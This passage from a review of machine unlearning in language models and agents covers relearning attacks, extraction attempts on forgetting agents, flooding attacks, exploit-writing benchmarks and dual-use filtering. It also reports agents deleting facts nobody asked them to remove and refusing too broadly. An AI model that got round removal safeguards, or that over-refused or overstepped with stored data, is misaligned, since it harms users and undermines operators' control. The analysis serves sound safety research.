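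But in Batorski and Swoboda's tests, on the same task and the same size of Llama, the retrained reference already had an overlap of 0.38, so an average of 0.41 after the attack is weak evidence that the facts came back. They did come back in one of the paper's examples, where a model wrote a forgotten author's full name after the attack. An average of 0.18 is well below what a model with no knowledge of the forgotten authors would score, so the apparent resistance may partly be an inability to write normal answers. In the same example, the model treated with Margin Calibration produced only punctuation before the attack and a fluent answer without the name afterward.

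### Where the cost falls

The largest loss was in TOFU's utility score, which covers retained authors, real authors and world facts. It fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on average when Yin and colleagues computed both scores with the same software. (Their main table shows a fall from 0.44, but its earlier scores come from different software.) Because the score is a harmonic mean, one very low measurement could account for the fall. For example, eight measurements of 0.60 and one of 0.015 would give 0.11.

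Larger models retained much more of their general knowledge. The table gives results for six methods before and after Margin Calibration. The overlap figures come from the 1-billion-parameter model, and the MMLU scores are percentages.

| Method | Overlap after relearning | MMLU, 1 billion parameters | MMLU, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.28 | 47.6 → 46.6 | 66.6 → 64.6 |
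| NPO | 0.35 → 0.25 | 47.7 → 44.2 | 66.7 → 65.4 |
| Primal-dual | 0.43 → 0.15 | 46.3 → 46.1 | 66.1 → 64.5 |
| JensUn | 0.45 → 0.15 | 47.9 → 44.5 | 66.9 → 23.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.46 → 0.03 | 47.9 → 34.7 | 66.7 → 65.0 |
| RMU | 0.47 → 0.03 | 46.8 → 26.8 | 65.8 → 64.3 |

In the small model, the two methods that increased resistance the most also reduced general knowledge the most. At 8 billion parameters, 11 of the 14 methods stayed within 3 points of their earlier MMLU scores, but JensUn fell to chance level. Its results on the small model would not have predicted this drop.

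Yin and colleagues then tested whether stopping sooner would avoid the damage. They tried 20 and 40 training steps instead of 80, as well as stopping when the margin had fallen a chosen amount below the reference's. Gradient difference still had zero utility in every case. They conclude that the training was targeting the wrong things, including words that forgotten and retained answers share.

Giving more weight to the term that protects general answers helped more. For gradient difference, it raised utility from 0.11 to 0.22 and lowered the overlap after relearning from 0.16 to 0.05. The same change made SimNPO much easier to reverse, raising its overlap from 0.03 to 0.19. Yin and colleagues say that a good stopping rule would have to take into account general ability and signs of past training as well as the margin, but they leave this to future work and don't offer a rule that an automated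 system could use.

### Whether robustness has to reduce utility

Within one method, stronger removal usually reduces utility. In *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026), raising one setting from 0.05 to 1 lowered a model's WMDP score from 40.7% to 25.9% and its MMLU score from 66.8% to 58.8%. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that higher learning rates made removal hold up better in conversation but reduced utility. The unlearned models in its main comparison already scored only 25% to 30% on MMLU, down from 57%.

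Comparisons between methods are less consistent. SimNPO damaged Llama's general knowledge more than OrthoGrad did in tests by Diamant and colleagues, yet an attack recovered nearly as much from the SimNPO model. On Zephyr, RMU was the most resistant of the five methods in biology and kept the highest MMLU score. A developer can therefore lose utility without gaining much robustness, and a better method can sometimes improve both.

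The loss of utility also depends on what the removal has to withstand. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that perturbing only about 0.1% of the parameters made removal much more resistant to compression on MUSE. *LUNE* (2025) trains small added components on substitute answers, and claims strong resistance to reworded prompts and the best utility of the methods it compares. LUNE's results come from its own tests, and resisting reworded prompts is easier than resisting an attacker who can retrain the model. Filtering the data before training or distilling a new model afterwards may be more durable against such an attacker.

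The trade-off between utility and safety guarantees that Barez and colleagues describe therefore appears in these measurements, but its size varies greatly. It is clearest for knowledge close to the target and when removal must resist relearning.

### Limits declared in advance

The acceptance rule proposed by Xu and colleagues keeps these concerns separate. With all three limits set in advance, a model passes only if

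V ≤ the maximum residual influence

Q ≥ the minimum utility

D ≤ the maximum unintended change

V is how much of the target a test still finds, Q is how well the model does its permitted work, and D is how much the model has changed elsewhere. The limits must hold on every path through which the information could leak, under every attack condition and at every time the operator has chosen to test. For an AI agent, these paths include its stored memory. The operator must also decide in advance how to treat uncertainty in the scores.

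The next table applies the rule to two invented models. Residual knowledge is a share of what the original model knew.

| | Limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual knowledge, direct questions | at most 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Residual knowledge, reworded questions | at most 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Residual knowledge, indirect questions | at most 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Residual knowledge after compression | at most 10% | 5% | 5% |
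| Residual knowledge after further training | at most 10% | **55%** | 9% |
| Utility kept | at least 95% | 98% | **90%** |
| Change in neighbouring subjects | at most 5% | 4% | **15%** |
| Average score | | 89% | 93% |

The average gives equal weight to knowledge removed, utility kept and neighbouring subjects left unchanged. If the operator accepts any average above 85%, both models pass. Under the rule, model A fails because more than half the knowledge returns after further training. Model B fixes this but does too much damage elsewhere, and its higher average hides this trade-off. Without the further-training test, model A would have met every remaining limit.

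Even a harmonic mean can hide a bad result. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses one to combine resistance to recovery with general ability, and its best method scores 55.2. A model could get that score with 55.2 on both measures, or with 40 for resistance and 89 for ability.

Rankings can also depend on which metrics the average includes. Xu and colleagues point to a comparison on TOFU in which SimNPO ranked above gradient difference when the score included privacy, but below it when privacy was left out. Declared limits avoid that problem, but someone still has to choose them.

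Xu and colleagues also ask operators to report both the share of known paths they tested and the share that passed, but neither figure accounts for unknown paths.

### What stronger tests do to an automated search

An automated search reliably improves only what its score measures, as EvoMU's accidental delay in relearning showed. Adding recovery tests to the score makes every candidate slower to evaluate. On the small workstation that Yin and colleagues used, Margin Calibration took about three minutes for a 1-billion-parameter model, and the whole run with its tests took 45 minutes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Margin Calibration took ten minutes and the whole run took five hours. At those rates, running 65 candidates, as many as EvoMU tried, would take two days for the small model and nearly two weeks for the larger one.

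Stronger tests also reject more candidates, sometimes wrongly. If an acceptable model has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent noisy tests, it has only a 36% chance of passing them all. Bad models can also pass by luck. If each of 65 bad candidates has a 5% chance of passing, about three will. A developer can retest the candidates that pass with new questions, and has to let the system report that no candidate passed.

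Automation can also find failures that people would miss. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, built a program that looks for harmless knowledge that unlearning has damaged. It first takes keywords from the forget set and writes harmless questions about them. It then trains a second language model, rewarding it for valid questions that the unlearned model answers badly. Another model removes invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set.

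The unlearned models gave answers of the lowest quality to as many as 75.2% of the keyword questions, although the original model could answer them. For the questions found by trial and error, the figure was 98.7%. A search can therefore find many failures outside the subject of the forget set, even in models that do well on fixed benchmarks. The 98.7% figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would see a failure, because the program kept only the questions that produced the worst answers.

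Ko and colleagues then added the damaged knowledge to the retain set, unlearned again and repeated the search. The program found new holes as the old ones closed, and restoring the harmless answers made it harder to keep the harmful ones out. A fixed list of generated questions would therefore go out of date as soon as the system trained on it. The testing program has to search each new model again, which adds computation to every round.

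## What happens when requests keep coming and the system has its own memory

A model that passes every test after one removal may fail after the hundredth. Each new request starts from a model that earlier requests have already changed, so small losses can add up. If each request removes 1% of the model's remaining utility, the model keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 requests. The actual loss will be smaller if later requests mostly damage abilities that are already damaged, and larger if each removal makes the model more fragile.

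### One request after another

A sequence of removal requests adds requirements that a single request doesn't have. According to *ICCU* (2026), the model's final behaviour shouldn't depend on the order of the requests, and a new removal should neither bring back material removed earlier nor reduce the model's general ability.

One reason losses can grow is what *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls "cascading degradation". Removing one set of data also weakens the model's memory of other data, including data that a later request will target. If the system then applies its usual amount of unlearning to data the model has already partly forgotten, it goes too far and damages other knowledge. In the paper's experiments, each removal in a sequence reduced utility more than the same removal applied on its own, even when the amount of forgetting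 was similar, and the losses grew as the sequence went on.

A later removal can also disturb an earlier one. Let F₁ be the forget loss for a finished request and g₁ its gradient. A small change *d* to the parameters alters F₁ by about g₁ · d. If g₁ · d is negative, the model forgets more of the old material than requested and may lose utility. If it is positive, the model starts to recover the old material. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) proposes updates at right angles to directions such as g₁, so that g₁ · d is zero. This keeps F₁ only approximately constant, because real training steps aren't infinitely small.

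In practice, repeated requests seem to harm retained knowledge more than earlier removals. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) applied five requests in a row to a model that handles both images and text. With every method, later requests only mildly affected earlier removals, but accuracy on retained knowledge gradually fell.

The decline isn't always gradual. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made four successive removals from MUSE's news articles, using SimNPO with and without an extra loss term that separates forgotten from retained text inside the model. These are the scores on retained knowledge after each request:

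| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| With the extra term at full weight | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| With the extra term at weight 0.3 | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |

At full weight, the extra term protected retained knowledge, but the forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60 over the four requests, while SimNPO's rose from 0.56 to 1.00. At weight 0.3, the model looked as good as SimNPO's for two requests, then collapsed on the third. An automated search that tested each candidate on a single removal would not have revealed this.

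The longest sequences come from Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, who ran up to 300 requests, whereas earlier studies typically ran fewer than ten. Their program, FIT, chooses a treatment for each request automatically:

1. It splits the request's text into chunks and skips those that closely resemble text it has already removed. It keeps a similar chunk if leaving it out would noticeably change the model's loss, because two sentences can be nearly identical and still name different people.
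2. It measures how sharply the loss reacts to small changes in the input, as a rough sign of how much the model relies on this text. If the reaction is weak, it uses an aggressive method, such as training on random labels. If it is strong, it uses a gentler one, such as NPO with a term that holds predictions on retained text steady.
3. It switches off each layer of the model in turn to see which ones matter most for the request, then trains only the top quarter.

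Xu and colleagues score each model by its distance from a reference trained only on the retained data. If F is the unlearned model's average on the forget set and F_ref is the reference's, the forgetting score is

max(0, 1 − |F/F_ref − 1|)

A model at half the reference's value scores 0.5, as does a model at one and a half times that value. Forgetting too much therefore lowers the score as much as forgetting too little, which isn't true of a score like EvoMU's. Applying the same formula to the retain set gives a retention score. The table lists the forgetting score and then the retention score for Llama 3 8B. ALKN is the method from the paper on cascading degradation, and O³ trains small add-on components and uses a detector to decide when to apply them. Plain gradient ascent isn't in the table because it scored zero on both measures at every stage and ended with MMLU accuracy close to guessing.

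| | 60 requests | 120 requests | 180 requests | 300 requests | MMLU after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 58.4 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 62.2 |
| O³ | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.63 | – |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 65.6 |

FIT's retention fell quickly to 0.71 and then stayed there, rather than following the compounding pattern. If every 60 requests had reduced retention by the same proportion as the first 60, it would have been 0.88⁵, or about 0.53, after 300. ALKN and O³ were ahead of FIT on both scores at 120 requests but behind it by 300.

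Much of FIT's success comes from choosing the method automatically. Without that automatic choice, retention fell from 0.82 after 60 requests to 0.07 after 300, and the model's final score on the GSM8K school maths test was 14% instead of 57%. This is good evidence for automating the choice, though it comes from short synthetic texts and a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built themselves.

Three hundred requests is also few for a large company. *CURaTE* (2026) expects thousands or millions, and avoids cumulative damage by leaving the weights unchanged and checking each query against a growing list of requests. Its performance didn't decline over ten rounds, but like other filters it suppresses knowledge that the model still holds. Xu and colleagues also consider an attacker who floods a system with removal requests until the model collapses. A fully automated system that changes the weights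 would need a limit on requests, or some other way to detect such an attack, because no person monitors it.

### WISE and lifelong editing

WISE, which Barez and colleagues cite for their claim about automated unlearning, also concerns long sequences of edits, but these edits correct facts rather than remove them. After any number of edits, the model should give the new answer to every question an edit covers and its original answer to every other question.

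Suppose an editor changes the model's answer to "Who runs the company?" from Smith to Jones. Wang and colleagues judge the result by three criteria:

- *Reliability* is the share of edited questions that the model answers with the new fact. They measure it after the last edit, so it falls if later edits undo earlier ones.
- *Generalization* is the same share for reworded questions, such as "Who is the company's boss?"
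- *Locality* is the share of unrelated questions to which the model still gives its original answer.

They call the conflict between these criteria an "impossible triangle". An editor that changes the model's weights can make a new fact available under many wordings, but the changes interfere with each other and with unrelated knowledge. An editor that leaves the weights alone can store each correction separately and swap it in when a matching question arrives. This protects everything else, but a reworded question often fails to match. The table gives reliability, generalization and locality, in that order, for Llama 2 7B on a set of factual questions:

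| | 1 edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (changes weights) | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.22 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.00 |
| FT-EWC (changes weights) | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.74 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.69 / 0.08 |
| GRACE (stores corrections) | 0.99 / 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.08 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.98 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.72 / 1.00 |

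The unedited model already answered 36% of these questions correctly, so 1,000 edits with ROME left it far worse than no editing would have.

WISE copies one weight matrix from a middle-to-late layer and puts all the edits into this copy, the "side memory". The original matrix never changes. For each question, a router chooses between the two. If W is the original matrix, W′ the copy and a(x) the activations that reach them for question x, the router computes

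s(x) = ‖a(x) · (W′ − W)‖

and uses the copy if s(x) is above a threshold, which is the smallest value that any edited question has produced. During editing, an extra loss term raises s(x) for edited questions and lowers it for unrelated ones.

To stop the edits from overwriting each other, WISE divides them into groups. Each group gets its own copy of the matrix and may change only a random part of it. If two groups may each change 20% of the numbers, about 4% (0.2²) of the numbers fall in both parts. WISE then merges the copies, using a rule to settle conflicts where the parts overlap. The merged version adds 0.64% to the model's parameters and about 3% to its response time.

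Wang and colleagues' claim that WISE overcomes the triangle is too strong. At 1,000 edits, WISE has the best average of reliability, generalization and locality, but its reliability has fallen from 0.98 to 0.77, below GRACE's 0.93. WISE also still trades these scores against each other. Removing the extra loss term for the router raised reliability to 0.84 and generalization to 0.79 but lowered locality from 1.00 to 0.72. At 3,000 edits, a version with several side memories averaged 0.73, and a router that always chose the right memory would have raised that to 0.82.

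Each criterion has a counterpart in unlearning. Earlier removals must last, rewording a question must not recover the removed information, and unrelated knowledge must survive. The interference that made ROME fail also resembles the effect of applying a simple unlearning method repeatedly. WISE therefore offers some evidence about sequences of removals, although it includes no unlearning experiments.

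Its remedy doesn't carry over, because the old fact is still in the original matrix. Anyone with the weights could bypass the router and recover the old answer, Smith. Wang and colleagues tested whether the model gave the new answer and had no reason to test whether someone could recover the old one. In their survey, Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that testers have checked what remains of the old association.

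### How deleted material comes back

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as web search. Many agents also store notes from past conversations and retrieve them when they seem relevant. The same fact can then be in the model's weights, in the agent's notes and on a web page the agent can find.

Suppose a patient asks a medical AI assistant to forget a diagnosis, and the developer unlearns it from the model's weights but leaves the assistant's saved notes alone. In the next conversation, the assistant retrieves an old note, mentions the diagnosis and saves a new summary that includes it. If the developer later trains the model on those conversations, the diagnosis returns to the weights. Deleting only the notes can fail too, because the model may recall the diagnosis from its weights and write it down again. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*,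 call this loop "backflow".

Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, handles both places in a fixed order:

1. It puts the target notes on a blocklist, which stops the agent from retrieving them.
2. It follows a record of which summaries and other items came from those notes, and deletes the ones that have no other source.
3. It deletes the notes themselves.
4. It trains the model to match the output of a randomly initialised network on the forgotten questions, while ordinary training on retained questions preserves the rest.

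The notes go first so that the deleted material isn't still available for retrieval while the model trains.

Items that draw on both deleted and retained data are hard to handle. A summary of a patient's whole year, for example, might draw on one deleted note and 20 others. The paper's formal definition requires deleting this summary, but the paper's procedure would keep it because other notes support it. Keeping it preserves useful information, but the deleted note's diagnosis stays in memory unless the program also rewrites the summary.

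Wang and colleagues tested the method on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. With 100 exam questions to forget, accuracy from memory fell from 78% to 14% on those questions and rose from 54% to 56% on retained ones. They also ran each half of the method separately. The last column shows how well a test can tell training data from other data, where 0.5 means no better than chance.

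| | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on new questions | Sign of past training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 89% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Memory only | 86% | 88% | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 74% | 91% | 0.58 |
| Both | 73% | 93% | 0.55 |

Most of the effect on accuracy came from changing the weights, and clearing the memory added only about a point. Combining the two helped more with hiding signs of past training than with accuracy. The agent still answered 73% of the forgotten questions correctly. An agent that had never seen them would probably score about 90%, since the original agent scored 91% on questions it had never seen. The 73% is therefore hard to interpret, because it neither matches a retrained agent nor shows that the knowledge is gone. The paper's main comparison is also rather one-sided, because the competing methods changed only the weights, not the memory.

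### When forgetting in the model doesn't last in the agent

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned TOFU into a test for agents. They took models that had unlearned ten of the invented authors and gave them a memory store, a tool for searching local pages, or both. They scored answers by token F1, which is twice the number of words that the model's answer and the correct answer share, divided by the total number of words in both. The score should be low for the forgotten authors and high for the other 190.

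Before unlearning, Qwen3-8B scored 43.6% on the authors to be forgotten and 43.4% on the others. Each cell below gives the same two scores after unlearning. KL minimization is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text.

| Qwen3-8B | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
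| KL minimization | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

KL minimization seems to forget the most when the model is tested alone, but the model also lost nearly as much knowledge about the authors it was meant to keep. The forget score rose from 16.8% to 30.1% when memory was added, and to 36.9% with both memory and search, the highest, and therefore worst, of the three methods. An automated system that tested only the model could therefore choose the method that does worst in the finished agent.

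Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning removed. This is uncertain because, according to a figure caption, the memory held no record of the forgotten authors. If so, the higher score can't come from retrieving those facts. Notes about other authors might instead have helped a damaged model write normal sentences, which share more words with any correct answer. One example does suggest that a fact returned. After NPO, the model described an author's childhood without mentioning the parents' jobs, but with memory it correctly added that the mother was a zoologist. Lin and colleagues also never gave the original model a memory or a search tool, so there is no baseline for the complete agent.

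The low scores with search don't show that search is safe, because they come partly from an agent that used its tool badly or not at all. With search alone, Qwen gave blank answers to between a quarter and more than half of the questions about the forgotten authors. In the complete agent with KL minimization, it searched for only 0.5% of these questions. An agent that searched well might recover much more.

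### Asking an agent to forget

So far the developer has chosen what to delete. In ordinary use, a person is more likely to tell the agent to forget something, such as their home address. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEMULA, a benchmark that tests whether agents do so. It contains long conversations between 50 invented users and an assistant, with 135 requests to forget. A request may cover one fact, several facts, a whole category such as medical information, a period of time, or something the agent could infer from other facts. It may also ask the agent to replace an old fact with a new one.

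Each conversation has a control version with small talk in place of the requests. An agent gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembered that fact in the control version, so a system with a poor memory can't pass by accident. Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with up to three language models. They also tested a model that keeps no separate memory and reads the whole conversation each time. These are the percentages for seven setups that use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

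| | Remembers without a request | Forgets on request | Keeps other facts | Resists attempts to extract the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 |
| LangMem | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 |
| A-MEM | 73.2 | 29.5 | 54.0 | 21.2 |
| SimpleMem | 90.6 | 17.9 | 84.7 | 20.0 |
| Mem0 | 87.9 | 17.0 | 86.7 | 12.6 |
| LightMem | 94.6 | 12.9 | 94.0 | 10.4 |
| Naive RAG | 72.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 11.8 |

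No setup fully handled more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most handled none. This measure is very strict because a request to delete one fact involves about 11 questions, including five extraction attempts and three checks on other facts, and the agent has to get them all right. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would pass only 31% of such requests. But the individual scores are also low. Only one setup in the table forgot more than half of what it should have, and none resisted more than 36% of the extraction attempts.

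Most of these systems fail because the deletion request never changes what they have stored. Naive RAG saves the request as conversation, alongside the fact it was supposed to delete. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LightMem updates its memory offline, so it can't act on the request during the conversation. These are gaps in the software rather than deep conflicts between goals, and a developer could presumably close some by giving the agent a working delete function.

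A delete function would still need to remove only what was requested. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to remove, including a user's street address, and kept only 20% of the other facts. The DeepSeek model that read the whole conversation often refused too broadly, answering that it didn't have the information in 66 of its 81 failures on facts it should have kept.

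Replacement requests were by far the easiest. With the two stronger language models, every setup gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value remained in the store, and no setup resisted more than 31% of attempts to extract it. WISE has the same limitation, since an agent can learn a new answer without losing the old one.

BEMULA uses synthetic conversations and covers only what an agent remembers from talking to its user. An agent that uses tools can also leave a fact in caches, logs and other companies' services. The operator can ask those companies to delete it, but Xu and colleagues point out that an acknowledgement from them doesn't establish that the data is gone.

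## Why general safety rules clash with particular contexts, and where people decide

An unlearning system can permanently remove exactly what its operator asked for and still produce the wrong model for some users. For example, instructions for breaking into a server are dangerous if a thief has them but useful to the engineer who protects the server. This conflict between general safety rules and the requirements of particular contexts is the third tension in the claim by Barez and colleagues.

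A removal rule has to cover rewordings and closely related facts to be safe, but it is only useful if it doesn't also block harmless neighbouring subjects or people with a good reason to ask. WISE sets two similar requirements for edited facts, generalization and locality.

Harmless questions about a subject such as viruses usually differ in wording from dangerous ones, so a more accurate unlearning method could learn to tell them apart. But two people can also type the same question. A model's weights determine the probability P(y|x) of each answer y to a prompt x, so who is asking matters only if x contains that information. Even then, an attacker can type "I'm authorized to test this server" as easily as an engineer can. A more accurate method can't solve this, because changing the weights changes the answer for everyone who enters the same prompt.

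Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people ask a model how to exploit a particular flaw. Of these, 50 are attackers and the rest are defenders. Answering a defender does 1 unit of good, and answering an attacker does 500 units of harm. The company could also vet its users, which would let in 6,000 of the defenders and one attacker.

| Policy | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 9,950 | 25,000 | −15,050 |
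| Answer no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer vetted users only | 6,000 | 500 | +5,500 |

With one set of weights and no vetting, the company can choose only between answering everyone and answering no one. Answering no one is better, but it leaves 9,950 defenders without help. If answering an attacker caused a harm of only 10, answering everyone would be best, with a net benefit of 9,450 compared with 5,990 for vetting. Context therefore matters most for knowledge that is both very dangerous and widely needed.

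### Knowledge of software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner didn't intend, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Defenders need to understand both. An engineer who receives a report of a flaw has to find it in the code, judge how serious it is and write a patch. The most convincing test of the patch is an exploit that works on the unpatched program and fails on the patched one. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) lists firmware analysis, patch verification and intrusion detection among the defensive tasks that share foundations with automated exploitation.

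Anthropic has published a detailed attempt to divide up this subject, for the filters on its language model Claude Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
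| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching known flaws, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits debugging malware and allows reverse-engineering it, though both require an understanding of how malware works, so the boundaries between permitted and prohibited use don't follow subject matter. For high-risk dual use, it says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which a forget set can't express.

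The boundaries also change over time. For Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, so a competitor's new model could change whether the same request was blocked. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, anyone may use it to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because searching compiled programs is more often an attacker's technique. A hospital that depends on an old program whose source code has been lost would have a good reason to search the compiled version, but the filter would probably block the request. A company can revise a filter without changing the model. If it used unlearning to enforce the same boundaries, it would have to train and test the model again after every revision, and sometimes restore knowledge it had removed.

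### Harmful abilities from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues give three reasons why unlearning has trouble with dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful uses. One is that harmful abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless knowledge. For example, a model might work out an exploit by combining basic programming concepts. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove those concepts, which would make the model useless for writing software.

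Barez and colleagues support this argument with examples but no measurements. The closest figures come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. In a benchmark called ExploitBench, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the patch that fixes it. With all safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs (54%). Information that is harmless in itself, such as a patch that every user of the software needs, can therefore help a strong model do something dangerous. But Mythos 5.1 hadn't unlearned anything for this test, and it probably already knew a lot about exploits.

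A more direct test would take a model that could program well but had never seen a text about exploits, and ask it to write an exploit. Testing an unlearned model is less conclusive, because it might succeed by using knowledge that survived the unlearning rather than by rebuilding the ability from harmless parts. Relearning tests often find such surviving knowledge.

Even if a model can rebuild an ability after removal, it may use that ability less reliably. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps that the model now has to work out for itself. If it has an independent 80% chance of getting each step right, it completes all ten in 11% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes them in 82%. The argument from harmless parts is therefore stronger when models reason better, and when an attacker can try many times and needs only one success.

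### The same knowledge in different settings

Barez and colleagues also argue that knowledge suitable for a trusted setting, such as detailed vulnerability information, may be dangerous elsewhere. No experiment is needed to show this when two people send the same prompt, but experiments can show how well unlearning separates harmful requests from harmless ones when the wording differs.

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tested this with 2,583 pairs of requests, each made up of a harmful request and a benign one about the same subject. The pairs cover 68 subjects, such as encryption and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Cybersecurity was the largest, with 302 pairs. Kale and Harris trained each model on answers to both kinds of request, then had it unlearn the harmful answers.

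Another language model scored how harmful the replies to the harmful requests were and how helpful the replies to the benign ones were. "Separation" is helpfulness minus harm. A model that treats the two kinds of request alike scores about zero, whether it helps with everything or with nothing. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
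| Gradient difference | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Refusal training | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on benign answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The last row shows the retrained reference model, and no unlearning method achieved more than half its separation. Gradient difference removed most of the harm but also most of the helpfulness. The other three unlearning methods kept over 80% of the helpfulness but left between a third and two-fifths of the harm. Refusal training did better than all four unlearning methods, though the test doesn't show whether the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

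Larger models may separate the two kinds of request better. With RMU, separation rose from 0.26 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.53 on a 32-billion-parameter one, although the larger model already scored 0.38 before this training. Results for individual subjects differed between models. On the smallest Qwen model, automation was among the three best-separated subjects for three of the four methods, while on Llama it was among the three worst for all four. A developer therefore can't assume that unlearning that separates the requests well in one model will do so in another.

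The benchmark may overstate how well methods separate harmful from benign answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones, so a method could have told them apart partly by style. The benchmark may also understate what unlearning can do, because Kale and Harris didn't tune the methods. They left out catastrophic subjects such as bioterrorism.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, measured how removing hazardous biology affects virology, its harmless neighbour. They put open-ended questions to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and had other language models judge the replies. Their own method, token inoculation, trains the model to refuse hazardous questions but leaves the knowledge in place. All the figures are percentages of replies:

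| | Hazardous biology: correct | Hazardous biology: refused | Hazardous biology: usable detail | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Refusal training | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| Token inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |

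The model lost 28% of its correct virology answers after RMU and 84% after NPO. It gave fewer correct hazardous answers after NPO than after RMU, but more replies with usable detail, such as quantities or procedures. A wrong answer can still help an attacker, so counting correct answers understates the danger that remains.

Token inoculation did the least damage to virology, but it beat RMU by only eight of the 166 questions, and Lee and colleagues ran each method once in this test. They also found that the subjects overlap in the model's activations. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations for multiple-choice questions, 43% of the virology questions fell within the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones.

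### Blind spots in the model's own safeguards

The third argument is that removing dangerous knowledge can weaken a model's defences. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new situations. For example, a coding assistant that had forgotten how attackers insert database commands into a web form might write a form that allows this. This argument also rests on examples, but token inoculation provides some evidence on the related question of whether a model needs to know a dangerous subject to refuse the right requests.

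Lee and colleagues train the model in two stages:

1. A program scores each sentence in a collection of biology papers for hazard and puts a special marker before the hazardous ones. The model trains on the marked papers.
2. The model trains on hazardous questions in two ways. When the marker is present, it learns to give the answer. When the marker is absent, it learns to refuse.

In use, the company never adds the marker, so the model refuses most hazardous questions. Users gain nothing by typing it themselves.

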